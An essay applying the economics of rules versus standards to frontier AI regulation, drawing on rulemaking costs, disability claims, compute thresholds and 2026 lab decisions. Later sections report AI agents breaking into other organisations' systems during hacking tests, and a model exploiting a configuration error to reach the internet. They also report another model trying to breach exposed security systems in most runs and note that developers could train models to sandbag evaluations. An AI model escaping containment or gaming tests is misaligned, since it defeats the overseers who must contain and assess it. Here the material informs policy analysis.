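A legislature can use rules for some parts of a statute and a standard for the rest. Suppose that a law on hazardous waste covers three common solvents, with 5,000 disposals each, and 200 rare chemicals, with 20 disposals each. A rule costs $1 million more per substance than a standard and saves $2,500 per disposal. Rules for all 203 substances would cost $203 million and save $47.5 million. Rules for the three solvents alone would cost $3 million and save $37.5 million, and the rare chemicals could stay under a general ban on hazardous disposal. A substance needs 400 disposals to recover the cost of its rule, and the average is about 94, so a legislature that looked only at the average would conclude that no rule was worth writing.

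A single decision can also raise several questions, some of which recur more than others. The Comptroller of the Currency, the US federal official who charters national banks, received about 120 applications a year in the 1970s, according to Diver. When the FAA wrote its age limit, it expected only 80 airline pilots to reach 60 by 1962. Yet the FAA wrote a rule, while the Comptroller relied on a list of factors, such as a bank's earning prospects and the needs of the community, without indicating how much weight each carried.

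Diver defends the Comptroller's vague standard. A new bank's chance of failing, or of dragging down a competitor, depends on its managers, its rivals and the local economy, which differ from one market to the next. Staff economists had tried to model these effects, with discouraging results. Applications were also cheap to decide, because the process was informal and one office controlled it. But the staff of the Senate Banking Committee had criticised the standard as vague in 1980, noting that the office's own reviewers often disagreed with one another, which suggests that it wasn't very transparent. Still, the reviewers' disagreement doesn't show that anyone could have written a reliable formula for such a hard forecast.

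Some questions did recur in every application. In 1976 the Comptroller barred any one person from owning more than 10 per cent of a new bank's stock and required at least $1 million in capital, while leaving most other matters open. About 120 applicants a year faced the stock question, while whether a particular town needed another bank might come up once. In 1980 the Comptroller replaced the numbers with phrases such as "sufficient" capital. Diver's point about varied markets better justifies leaving community need open than leaving stock ownership open. A frontier AI decision also combines several questions, so some of those questions may arise much more often than the decisions do.

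Diver notes that lawmakers also tend to split a law by defining the offence precisely and leaving the punishment vague. Everyone who might commit the offence has to know the definition, but only the officials who deal with proven offenders have to work out a punishment, and the right punishment depends on many circumstances. When there are many offenders, the punishments become precise too. Of the four federal agencies whose penalties Diver studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent penalty standard. Four agencies are a small sample, but the pattern matches the cost model's prediction.

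Splitting works only if people can rely on the fixed part. If a court could punish a firm under the general ban for disposing of a common solvent exactly as the rule prescribed, the firm would still need advice about the ban and would save nothing. Exemptions can also reduce the savings. Diver warns that arbitrary rules attract requests for waivers, and that handling these requests can use up many of the same resources as applying a standard.

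### Rules that go out of date

The number of acts also depends on how long a rule lasts. If λ acts occur each year and the rule lasts T years before somebody has to replace it, then

n = λT.

If firms take advice whether the law is a rule or a standard, and there are 100 acts a year, the solvent rule must last more than four years to justify its extra $1 million cost. With ten acts a year, it must last more than 40 years. Rules can therefore be a poor choice even in a busy field, if each version applies for only a few months.

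Kaplow argues that the prospect of change makes rules less valuable but not worthless, since people benefit from their guidance in the meantime. Change is a problem for standards as well. A court can adapt a standard to new conditions without anyone amending it, but people then have to predict both the conditions and the court's response, which makes advice more expensive.

In Fon and Parisi's model of changing conditions, the lawmaker can choose any level of detail, from a vague standard to a very detailed rule. Extra detail is more useful at first but goes out of date sooner. In an invented example, a simple rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard, saves $2,500 per act in its first year, and loses 10 per cent of its remaining usefulness each year thereafter. A detailed rule costs $2.4 million more to write than a standard, saves $4,000 per act at first, and loses 12.5 per cent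 a year. The table gives the net saving from each rule over its whole life, ignoring interest.

| Acts per year | Speed of change | Simple rule | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Normal | $1.5 million | $0.8 million |
| 300 | Normal | $6.5 million | $7.2 million |
| 300 | Doubled | $2.75 million | $2.4 million |
| 600 | Doubled | $6.5 million | $7.2 million |

More acts favour the detailed rule, and faster change favours the simple one. If the number of acts doubles from 300 to 600 and the speed of change also doubles, the comparison stays the same. The result also depends on whether change affects both rules equally. If the detailed rule lost 25 per cent of its usefulness a year while the simple one still lost 10 per cent, the simple rule would be better however many acts there were.

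Kaplow answers the argument from obsolescence in the 1992 article by arguing that lawmakers can choose how easy a rule is to amend. If a legislature is slow, it can let an agency update the details. Suppose an agency can revise the solvent rule for $100,000. Each new version then pays for itself after 40 acts, which takes about five months at 100 acts a year. Lawmakers can reduce the cost only so far, because even with a shorter amendment procedure, somebody still has to find out what the new rule should be.

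The reason a rule has gone out of date also matters. Kaplow considers a regulator that bans a product after discovering that it was dangerous all along. Past sales probably did harm too, and making sellers liable for them gives firms a reason to attend to safety before the regulator acts. But if a pollutant becomes harmful only because farmers have introduced a new kind of crop, earlier releases hurt nobody, and there is no reason to penalise them. An amendment that applies only to future conduct gives firms no reason to look for dangers that the regulator has missed. A standard can give them one, because a court may hold a firm responsible for a danger that no rule mentioned when the firm acted.

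The FAA had the power to amend its age limit throughout its dispute with the pilots. In 1982, after more than 20 years of complaints, it announced that it would reconsider the limit, but the limit stayed at 60 until Congress raised it to 65 in 2007.

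## What writing and applying laws costs in practice

The $1 million price of the solvent rule was invented, but American agencies do spend sums of that order. When a US federal agency proposes a significant rule, usually one that will cost the economy more than $100 million a year, it must set out the rule's costs and benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. Johnson and Muehlmann (1997), in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, collected the costs of 85 such analyses for the Congressional Budget Office. The analyses came from six offices in four agencies, including the FAA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and most dated from 1990 to 1996. They cost $570,000 on average, in 1995 dollars, with a median of $270,000 and a range from $14,000 to more than $6 million.

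Suppose these sums were values of k, the extra cost of writing a rule. If firms take advice under either form of law, so that a rule saves $2,500 per act, the savings cover the cost of the average analysis after 228 acts and the median one after 108. The cheapest takes six acts and the most expensive more than 2,400. The average cost is therefore a poor guide to what the next rule will cost. Agency staff told Johnson and Muehlmann that the cost depended on how complex the rule was, what information it required and how much political disagreement there was. Their accounts are anecdotal, but they fit Diver's view that reaching agreement is part of the cost of a rule.

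The figures are also an imperfect measure of k. They leave out the engineering and risk studies that agencies need before they can start an impact analysis. The agencies also had to estimate staff hours, because staff don't record them by task. But k includes only what a rule costs beyond a standard, and an agency that issued a broad standard with equally large economic effects would have to write an impact analysis too.

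Even so, these sums are small compared with the effects of the rules. The average analysis cost about half of one per cent of the $100 million annual effect at which a rule counts as significant. Johnson and Muehlmann also cite a 1987 study in which the EPA put the total cost of its recent analyses at about $10 million and the expected improvement in its rules at $10 billion. The EPA was judging its own work, but even if it overstated the benefit a hundredfold, the benefit would still have been ten times the cost. For laws with effects this large, saving public money on drafting is a poor reason to choose a standard.

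### The years a rule takes

Rules also take a long time to write. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, which found that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at the EPA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, picked 16 rules at random from eight offices for *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Sixteen rules are too few for a reliable average for the whole government.

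The slowest agency in these studies is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the safety standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and one took 19. (OSHA calls them standards, but many are rules in the economic sense.) Officials and outside experts blamed additional procedures, changing priorities and the courts' demanding review of OSHA's evidence.

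Delay matters most when a rule has a short useful life. Suppose firms switch to a new solvent every six years, and the regulator starts work on a rule as soon as each solvent appears. With 100 disposals a year, a rule ready immediately would govern 600 disposals and save $1.5 million, more than the $1 million it costs to write. If the rule takes four years, it governs only 200 disposals and saves $500,000, which is less than the same $1 million drafting cost.

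Frontier AI changes faster than agencies write rules. If an agency had begun writing a rule in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had taken the four years that GAO found to be average, it would publish the rule in October 2026. The agency would have started with evidence about systems that hardly anyone still uses.

OSHA deals with the delay by falling back on a standard. American employers have a general duty to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards, and OSHA can enforce this duty where it has written no specific rule. GAO gives the example of a large retailer that OSHA cited in 2009 after a crowd of holiday shoppers crushed a worker to death. The law also lets OSHA issue emergency rules, but GAO reported in 2012 that the agency had issued none since 1983, because it found the necessary evidence too hard to assemble.

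A regulator that already knows its industry may write rules faster. Officials at the Mine Safety and Health Administration told GAO that what inspectors learn by visiting every mine at least twice a year helps the agency write rules. OSHA, which covers more than eight million worksites, has to arrange time-consuming visits to learn about a hazard. Part of k is therefore the cost of learning about an industry from scratch. A regulator with regular access to a handful of companies might avoid much of that cost.

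### A code written in nine months

The European Union produced detailed guidance for advanced AI much faster than American agencies usually write rules. Its AI Act imposes broadly worded duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and further duties on the makers of the most advanced ones. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Companies don't have to sign the code, but following it is one way to show that they comply with the Act.

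According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. The Commission had appointed the experts responsible for the safety and security chapter nine months earlier, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, missed a May deadline, and finished on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began to apply.

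The Commission finished so quickly partly because the experts left the hardest questions open. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains 18 commitments, 16 of them only for the most advanced models, but no numerical performance indicators, and readers were told not to expect any in the final version. In that final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each company commits to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. Under the code, appropriate measures will also often have to match at least the "state of the art", unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

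But a company must define its levels of risk in advance, in measurable terms based on what models can do, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That prevents it from relaxing its criteria when it is about to release a product. In effect, the code is a standard that requires each company to write its own rule.

This arrangement moves part of k from the public to the companies. They know more about their models than an outside drafter would, but each has to pay for similar work, like dry cleaners who each commission a study of the same solvent. The duplication is tolerable when there are few companies. The regulator has to decide whether each company's measures are appropriate, so it still bears the cost of applying a standard.

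The code may have been expensive to write even though drafting took only nine months. If each of 1,000 participants spent 40 hours on it and their time was worth $100 an hour, their contributions alone cost $4 million. These figures are invented, but only four of Johnson and Muehlmann's 85 analyses cost more than $2 million. Participants and their employers would have borne most of the expense, so it would not appear in public budgets.

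### More than a million disability claims

The best figures on the cost of applying a law come from one of Diver's case studies, American disability insurance. It pays benefits to workers who can no longer do any substantial work because of a medical condition. Until 1978, officials used their own judgement, with help from vocational experts, to decide how a claimant's age, education and work experience affected the claim. The Social Security Administration then adopted a table, known as the grid, that combines these facts with the claimant's remaining physical capacity to classify the claimant as "disabled" or "not disabled".

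The system received 1.23 million claims in 1981. An average claim cost $171 to process in 1978, a hearing cost between $500 and $1,000, and the whole system cost $327 million to run that year. Officials in 50 state agencies made the initial decisions, and about 700 administrative law judges heard appeals. With so many people applying the law, two claimants in the same condition could easily get different decisions.

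Even if the grid saved only $50 per hearing, a tenth of the lower estimate, it would have saved about $14 million in 1981, when claimants requested 281,700 hearings. That is more than twice the cost of a $6 million impact analysis. With this many cases, a saving in e too small to notice in a single hearing can cover the cost of writing a very careful rule.

The grid's actual savings are harder to determine. The average time for a hearing fell from 249 days in 1976 to 145 in 1979, and the average time for an initial award fell from 110 days in 1976 to 85 in 1978. But the Social Security Administration adopted the grid only in 1978, so most of the improvement in initial awards must have had other causes. Requests for hearings also more than doubled between 1974 and 1981 while claims fell slightly, so there is no visible sign of the drop in disputes that a clearer law is supposed to bring.

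Diver's study of immigration decisions describes officials deciding cases without a rule. Congress gave the Attorney General discretion to let some temporary visitors stay permanently. The Immigration and Naturalization Service, which decided for him, listed favourable and unfavourable factors but gave them no weights. An earlier study by Abraham Sofaer found that the Service eventually reversed more than 90 per cent of the refusals that applicants appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not show that 90 per cent of all refusals were mistakes. But the Service had to decide the appealed cases at least twice, and Sofaer found that refusals based on discretion were more likely to be overturned than refusals based on the explicit conditions in the statute.

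In 1979 the Service proposed a rule that listed six unfavourable factors and five favourable ones, and required officials to grant any application with no unfavourable factors. It withdrew the proposal less than two years later, saying that nobody could foresee every relevant circumstance. Some of its district officials had feared that lawyers would use the new wording to bring endless appeals. Diver found this fear implausible because the Service was already losing so many appeals.

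### How people misjudge a standard

A standard may also lead to more trials and more expensive ones. In the economic theory of litigation, two sides go to court when the amount the plaintiff expects to win exceeds the amount the defendant expects to pay by more than their combined legal costs. If the plaintiff expects to win $600,000, the defendant expects to pay $400,000, and a trial would cost them $150,000 in total, no settlement will satisfy both. Under a rule, their predictions should be closer, so they are more likely to settle.

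Korobkin argues that psychology makes this difference larger. In one set of experiments, researchers gave people the same facts about a lawsuit and asked some to play the plaintiff and others the defendant. Each group thought the facts favoured its own side. Because of this self-serving bias, when the two sides disagree about a case, the plaintiff usually expects more than the defendant does, which pushes them towards court. Without the bias, the plaintiff would be as likely to expect less than the defendant, which would help them settle.

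In Kaplow's appendix every accident leads to a court case, so the model leaves out any difference in how often accidents go to trial. Suppose a trial costs $100,000 under a rule and $150,000 under a standard, and that 5 per cent of accidents go to trial under the rule but 15 per cent do under the standard. The average court cost per accident is then $5,000 under the rule and $22,500 under the standard. Of the $17,500 difference, $15,000 comes from the additional trials and only $2,500 from the higher cost of trials that would happen under either. A study that measured e by comparing the cost per trial under a rule and under a standard would miss most of the difference.

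The same bias affects what people do before anything goes wrong. Korobkin points out that drivers who think well of their own driving will assume their speed is reasonable, whereas economists usually expect a vague law to make people too cautious, because they want to be sure of complying. These drivers will also underestimate I, so they may not pay for advice even when c is quite low.

Judges and juries are prone to hindsight bias, because people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A court asking whether a firm took reasonable care may therefore fault precautions that were sensible at the time. Korobkin notes that even well-trained and experienced decision-makers find the bias hard to overcome, although a court can sometimes keep the outcome from a jury until the jury has decided what care was reasonable. The bias matters much less when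 a court only has to check whether a driver exceeded 55 mph. A reviewer who decides before the act can't be biased by the outcome, because it isn't known yet.

Rules can also influence people who aren't worried about a penalty. If a town bans noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, considerate residents may take the number as a guide to good manners and turn their music down. But a badly chosen limit can mislead even considerate residents, since some who would otherwise have kept their music quieter may now decide that 99 decibels is acceptable.

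The experiments that Korobkin describes tested how people judge evidence, probabilities and possessions. None compared a rule with a standard, so he inferred what the results might mean for the form of a law. He found some effects that support rules and others that support standards, and no general way to tell which were larger. His argument that hindsight bias affects courts applying a standard is fairly direct, because a court deciding whether someone took reasonable care faces much the same task as the people in the experiments. His suggestion about noise limits and good manners is more speculative.

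### Cheap triggers and expensive ones

Disability claims also show that a rule is cheap to apply only if its trigger, the fact that decides whether it applies, is cheap to measure. An official can read the answer from the grid in seconds, but first has to find out how much physical work the claimant can still do, which takes medical evidence and some judgement. The grid only saves officials the work of deciding what the facts mean. Diver thought that they would have to gather most of the same evidence under a simpler standard too.

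Proposals for regulating frontier AI use two kinds of trigger. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. For example, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as materially helping someone make a biological weapon.

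Engineers can estimate training compute quite easily. For a common type of model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). A regulator can check this against the hardware: 20,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 60 days would do about 4.1 × 10²⁵. Lawyers might argue about whether to include later rounds of training, but both estimates put the model well above the EU's threshold, and neither requires running the model.

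Measuring a dangerous capability may require an experiment. Suppose 10 per cent of untrained people can complete a relevant laboratory task with an ordinary internet connection, and a regulator wants to know whether a model would raise this to 20 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 people with the model and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At $5,000 per participant, the trial would cost $2 million. Only four of the 85 impact analyses cost more than that, so applying this threshold to one model could cost more than an agency usually spends analysing a whole rule.

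The result may not settle the question either. The participants might do better with different instructions, additional software or more practice, and the regulator would have to decide whether a safe substitute for the real task was close enough to it. A developer can then change the model, and much of the work has to be repeated for each new one. The cost of that work is therefore part of e, or part of c if the developer does the testing to find out how the law applies to its model.

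Whether a capability threshold is a rule or a standard depends on how much its drafters decide in advance. "Material help with a biological weapon" is a standard, because somebody has to decide for each model what counts as material. "A score above 70 per cent on this list of questions" is a rule, and a computer can apply it in an afternoon. But a model could score 80 per cent and be useless in a laboratory, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the list. The rule would cost less to apply than the standard, but only because it measures something less important.

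Compute has the same weakness. A small model trained with better methods can be more dangerous than a large one trained badly, so a compute threshold is bound to be over- and underinclusive. The threshold is more useful for deciding which models to test. If 50 developers each had one model and 40 models fell below the threshold, testing only the other ten would cost $20 million instead of $100 million. The saving is worthwhile only if few of the 40 untested models are dangerous. Diver describes a similar arrangement for disability claims, in which officials settle the easy cases with simple tests and examine the closer ones in more detail.

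### When software does the legal work

AI could reduce the costs of drafting (k), legal advice (c) and adjudication (e). A language model can draft rules and look for gaps in them, help a firm predict how a court would treat its plans, and help an adjudicator apply the law to a case. Cheaper drafting favours rules, while cheaper advice and adjudication favour standards, so the net effect depends on which costs fall most.

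The solvent example shows how closely these effects can balance. In the first row of the table, advice costs $1,000 under a rule and $15,000 under a standard, and knowing the law is worth $11,000 to each firm. The following rows suppose that software reduces the price of advice about the standard to $1,500, the extra cost of writing a rule to $100,000, or both. In the last row, the extra cost of applying a standard in court also falls, from $50,000 to $5,000.

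| What becomes cheaper | Extra cost of writing a rule | Saving per act from a rule | Rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $10,500 | from 96 acts |
| Advice | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | above 1,000 acts |
| Drafting | $100,000 | $10,500 | from 10 acts |
| Advice and drafting | $100,000 | $1,000 | above 100 acts |
| Advice, drafting and courts | $100,000 | $550 | from 182 acts |

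When both advice and drafting become cheaper, the break-even point barely changes, but a wrong choice costs less. A legislature that writes a rule for only 50 acts wastes $475,000 in the first row and $72,500 in the last. If all three costs kept falling, the choice between a rule and a standard would eventually hardly matter.

If firms could ask a program whether a court would allow a particular disposal, and the courts always agreed with the program, a standard would be hard to tell from a rule. The statute might still require only "reasonable" disposal, but firms would know the answer before they acted, as they would under a written rule. Kaplow's point about the government study that everyone knows courts will rely on applies here too, because the people who built and approved the program would have written the rule.

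This would work best for conduct that courts already deal with often. A program can learn how judges treat ordinary negligence from thousands of decisions, but it has few decisions to learn from when conduct is rare and new. Software therefore reduces c least where the cost model gives a legislature the best reason to choose a standard. In those cases, a confident prediction based on three old decisions might be worse than none, because firms would act on it.

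A language model also can't look up facts that nobody knows. If advice about a solvent is expensive because somebody has to test the solvent, the model can summarise existing research and design the test, but somebody still has to run it. The same is true of a laboratory trial with 400 people. As legal work gets cheaper, finding facts makes up a larger share of the total cost.

A program acting as adjudicator might avoid some of the problems that Korobkin describes. A court could show it the firm's plans without mentioning the accident, which is difficult with a human judge who may already have heard about it. But a program trained on past judgments might have learned their hindsight bias. A program might also be consistently wrong, as a rule can be, such as Diver's example of a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel. Testing for consistency is therefore not enough, and testing for accuracy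 requires somebody to know the right answers.

### What lawmakers don't know

Posner objected that legislatures can't estimate these costs, and the official studies support his objection with better evidence than he offered. An agency should know k better than any other quantity in the model, because it pays most of that cost. Yet Johnson and Muehlmann found that none of the agencies they reviewed tracked the total cost of each analysis, and twelve years later GAO found that agencies still had little data on the staff hours and money spent on their rules. The advice cost is even harder to measure, because firms pay it privately and those that go without advice have no bill to count.

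Comparing the costs can require very different knowledge from writing the rule, although Posner also thought that a legislature able to do the first would know enough to do the second. An official who doesn't know which injuries prevent a person from working can still know that more than a million people a year claim disability benefits. With that many claims, a rule is worth writing at any cost in the range Johnson and Muehlmann found, even if it saves only a few dollars per claim. The model is useful here because the choice depends on the number of claims, which is already known. The official would still need years of medical and vocational research to fill in the grid.

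The model also helps a regulator decide what to measure when the choice between a rule and a standard is less obvious. Suppose 300 firms use a solvent and a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard. The choice depends on whether advice about the standard costs firms more than it is worth to them. If it does, the rule needs to govern only 96 acts to justify its extra cost, compared with more than 400 if advice costs $3,000. The regulator can learn much of this by asking ten firms what their lawyers charge, which is much cheaper than studying the solvent. Ten unnecessary telephone calls would waste little, though Posner could object that the regulator must first decide whether to make them.

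Korobkin accepts that neither economics nor psychology can supply a formula for choosing between rules and standards. Analysts can give lawmakers a list of considerations, but cannot tell them how much weight each deserves in a particular case. He remarks that this choice seems better guided by a standard than by a rule.

Posner describes how courts manage without any such analysis. When earlier cases with similar facts have come out the same way, a court may derive a rule from them. When such cases are few or inconsistent, it may use a standard instead. Posner presents this as evidence that courts don't follow Kaplow's model, but the results are close to what the model recommends, because consistent cases accumulate where conduct is frequent and similar. Legislatures similarly copy older statutes and the laws of other countries. Neither practice helps much with frontier AI, where there are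 few past decisions to follow and no laws that have been tested for long.

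## How many frontier AI decisions there are

In Kaplow's model, n is the number of acts that raise the same question. One company can raise the same question many times, so n can be much larger than the number of companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. If n were that small, a legislature following the model would hardly ever write a rule, since the solvent rule had to govern at least 96 acts even in the case most favourable to it.

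### Companies, models and releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The list runs to mid-2025 and covers 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two of the numerical estimates exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers often keep secret how much compute they used, so Epoch AI infers some figures from a model's scores on standard tests, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

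The totals are growing quickly. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, plausibly between 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and extend the trends of that time. The number of models a law would cover may differ somewhat from these totals. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to models offered only outside the EU, but that it might apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

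These totals are cumulative, and most of the older models no longer require decisions. A better measure of current activity is the number of new models whose training runs are within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for this number stays between 14 and 16 a year.

Releases outnumber new training runs because a developer can release several versions of one model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. If each of the five to ten American firms released six models a year, the total would be 30 to 60 releases a year.

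### Many decisions about one model

Developers make many choices about a model before they release it. After pre-training, the initial training on text, they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens behaviour that scores well. Epoch AI's forecast counts a pre-trained model and all its later versions as one model, so a new RL run does not raise the total. But several of OpenAI's hardest choices in the summer of 2026 were about RL runs.

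In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each workload separately before letting the work resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

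Meanwhile OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability, and it began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It still planned to open the model's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people who defend computer systems.

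OpenAI therefore made at least eight choices about Astra and related models between July and 1 September, not counting the workloads it reviewed one by one. On 20 September it paused training again because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During that pause it also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

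Anthropic's announcement of 30 November also contained several decisions. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to at least January. Smaller-scale internal research continued, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to research more capable ones.

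Outsiders can easily miss decisions of this kind. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the stock market prospectus it filed on 26 October. Most newspapers treated the delay as news five weeks later. A count of public announcements therefore gives only a minimum.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| American frontier developers | 5 to 10 |
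| Developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 in mid-2025 |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 in mid-2025, with 103 to 306 forecast by the end of 2028 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 in mid-2025, with about 30 forecast by the start of 2027 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 to 16 a year |
| Releases | 30 to 60 a year, if each American developer makes six |
| Major choices about new models | about 120 a year, if each of 15 models requires eight |

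The last row is the least certain. Most models probably require fewer public changes of plan than Astra, which had an unusually eventful summer. But the count of eight includes only what OpenAI chose to disclose, so it may be too low.

### How alike the decisions are

A rule is useful for 120 decisions only as far as they raise the same questions. Some plainly do. According to KTVU's list of incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. A misconfigured test had given Meta's model access to the internet. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations.

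The question of whether a hacking test is properly cut off from the internet came up at four companies, including 141,000 times at one of them. A regulator can require a sealed test environment without understanding how the companies' models differ in ability. For this question, n is larger than it was for the dry cleaners.

OpenAI went from a standard to a rule on such matters within a few weeks. At first it considered each workload separately, but by 18 August it had written general requirements and started to apply them. Workloads that run code written by a model must be isolated from other systems, and the riskier ones must be cut off from the internet in a way that keeps a single breach from letting a model out. OpenAI also monitors all RL training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. If the monitoring detects a likely breach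 of a critical boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. This rule leaves staff little to weigh up, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

It was harder to write a rule for deciding whether Astra was safe enough to release. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* gives no pass mark for either test.

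A lawmaker could have set a minimum refusal rate. Astra would have met a requirement to refuse 90 per cent of forbidden requests, but that figure would be hard to defend as a general rule. The 8.5 per cent of requests that Astra failed to refuse matter more in a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems than in a weaker one. They matter less if other safeguards catch what the model fails to refuse. Somebody has to consider these facts together, and the combination will be different for the next model.

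Anthropic's condition for going ahead is even more open-ended. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is a standard that the company applies to itself.

Most frontier decisions contain questions of both kinds. A developer has to decide whom to tell about a new model and when, how to protect the weights, what to report after an incident, and which tests to run before release. These questions recur with every model, so by Kaplow's analysis they should be answered by rule. Incident reports alone can be numerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A rule on what such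 a notice must contain and when it must arrive would have applied more than 100 times at one company.

Under the cost model, a standard is the better choice for deciding whether a particular model's test results and safeguards are good enough, because this is the part that varies most. The law Amodei proposes is divided in much the same way. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, developers would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it inside the company, and independent testers would examine the model. A regulator could block training or use if the risks were unacceptable. The duty to assess the risks is a rule, while "unacceptable" is a standard. If 15 new models a year each needed an assessment before training, before internal use and before release, the rule would apply 45 times a year.

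The boundary between the two kinds of question moves as people learn. OpenAI designed the test with exposed security systems in response to the Hugging Face break-in, so a law written that June could not have required it. Now that the test exists, a regulator could require a version of it for every new model. This is Kaplow's argument for precedent, except that here the first case produced a reusable test instead of a judgment.

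Some apparent rules also require judgement about what they cover. Anthropic's 14-day wait has an exact length, but someone has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and research on safety and security is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research is exempt. Much research could be classified either way, since a better way to train a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. If most research were like that, the wait would work as a standard despite its precise length.

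### Choosing the class

Before a rule can apply to a frontier decision, the law has to define which models or companies are at the frontier. Lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds, although compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains the main attraction of these thresholds, which is that a developer can estimate the computation before training starts but usually can't measure a model's capabilities until training is over. A capability threshold therefore comes too late to regulate the decision to train.

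Two versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, show how lawmakers can correct a compute threshold in opposite directions. The May version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. To address underinclusion, it also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024, which would have caught later models that achieved the same ability with less computation. The final version dropped that addition and instead addressed overinclusion by leaving out models that cost less than $100 million to train, which would have exempted large models once computing became cheap.

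Lawmakers could also define the frontier by what regulators know. American chemicals law, for example, restricts any "new" substance, meaning one that is not on a list the EPA keeps. A similar law on AI would cover a model until regulators understood its abilities and risks, and then stop covering it. This fits the cost model fairly well, but somebody would have to judge case by case when a model had become familiar.

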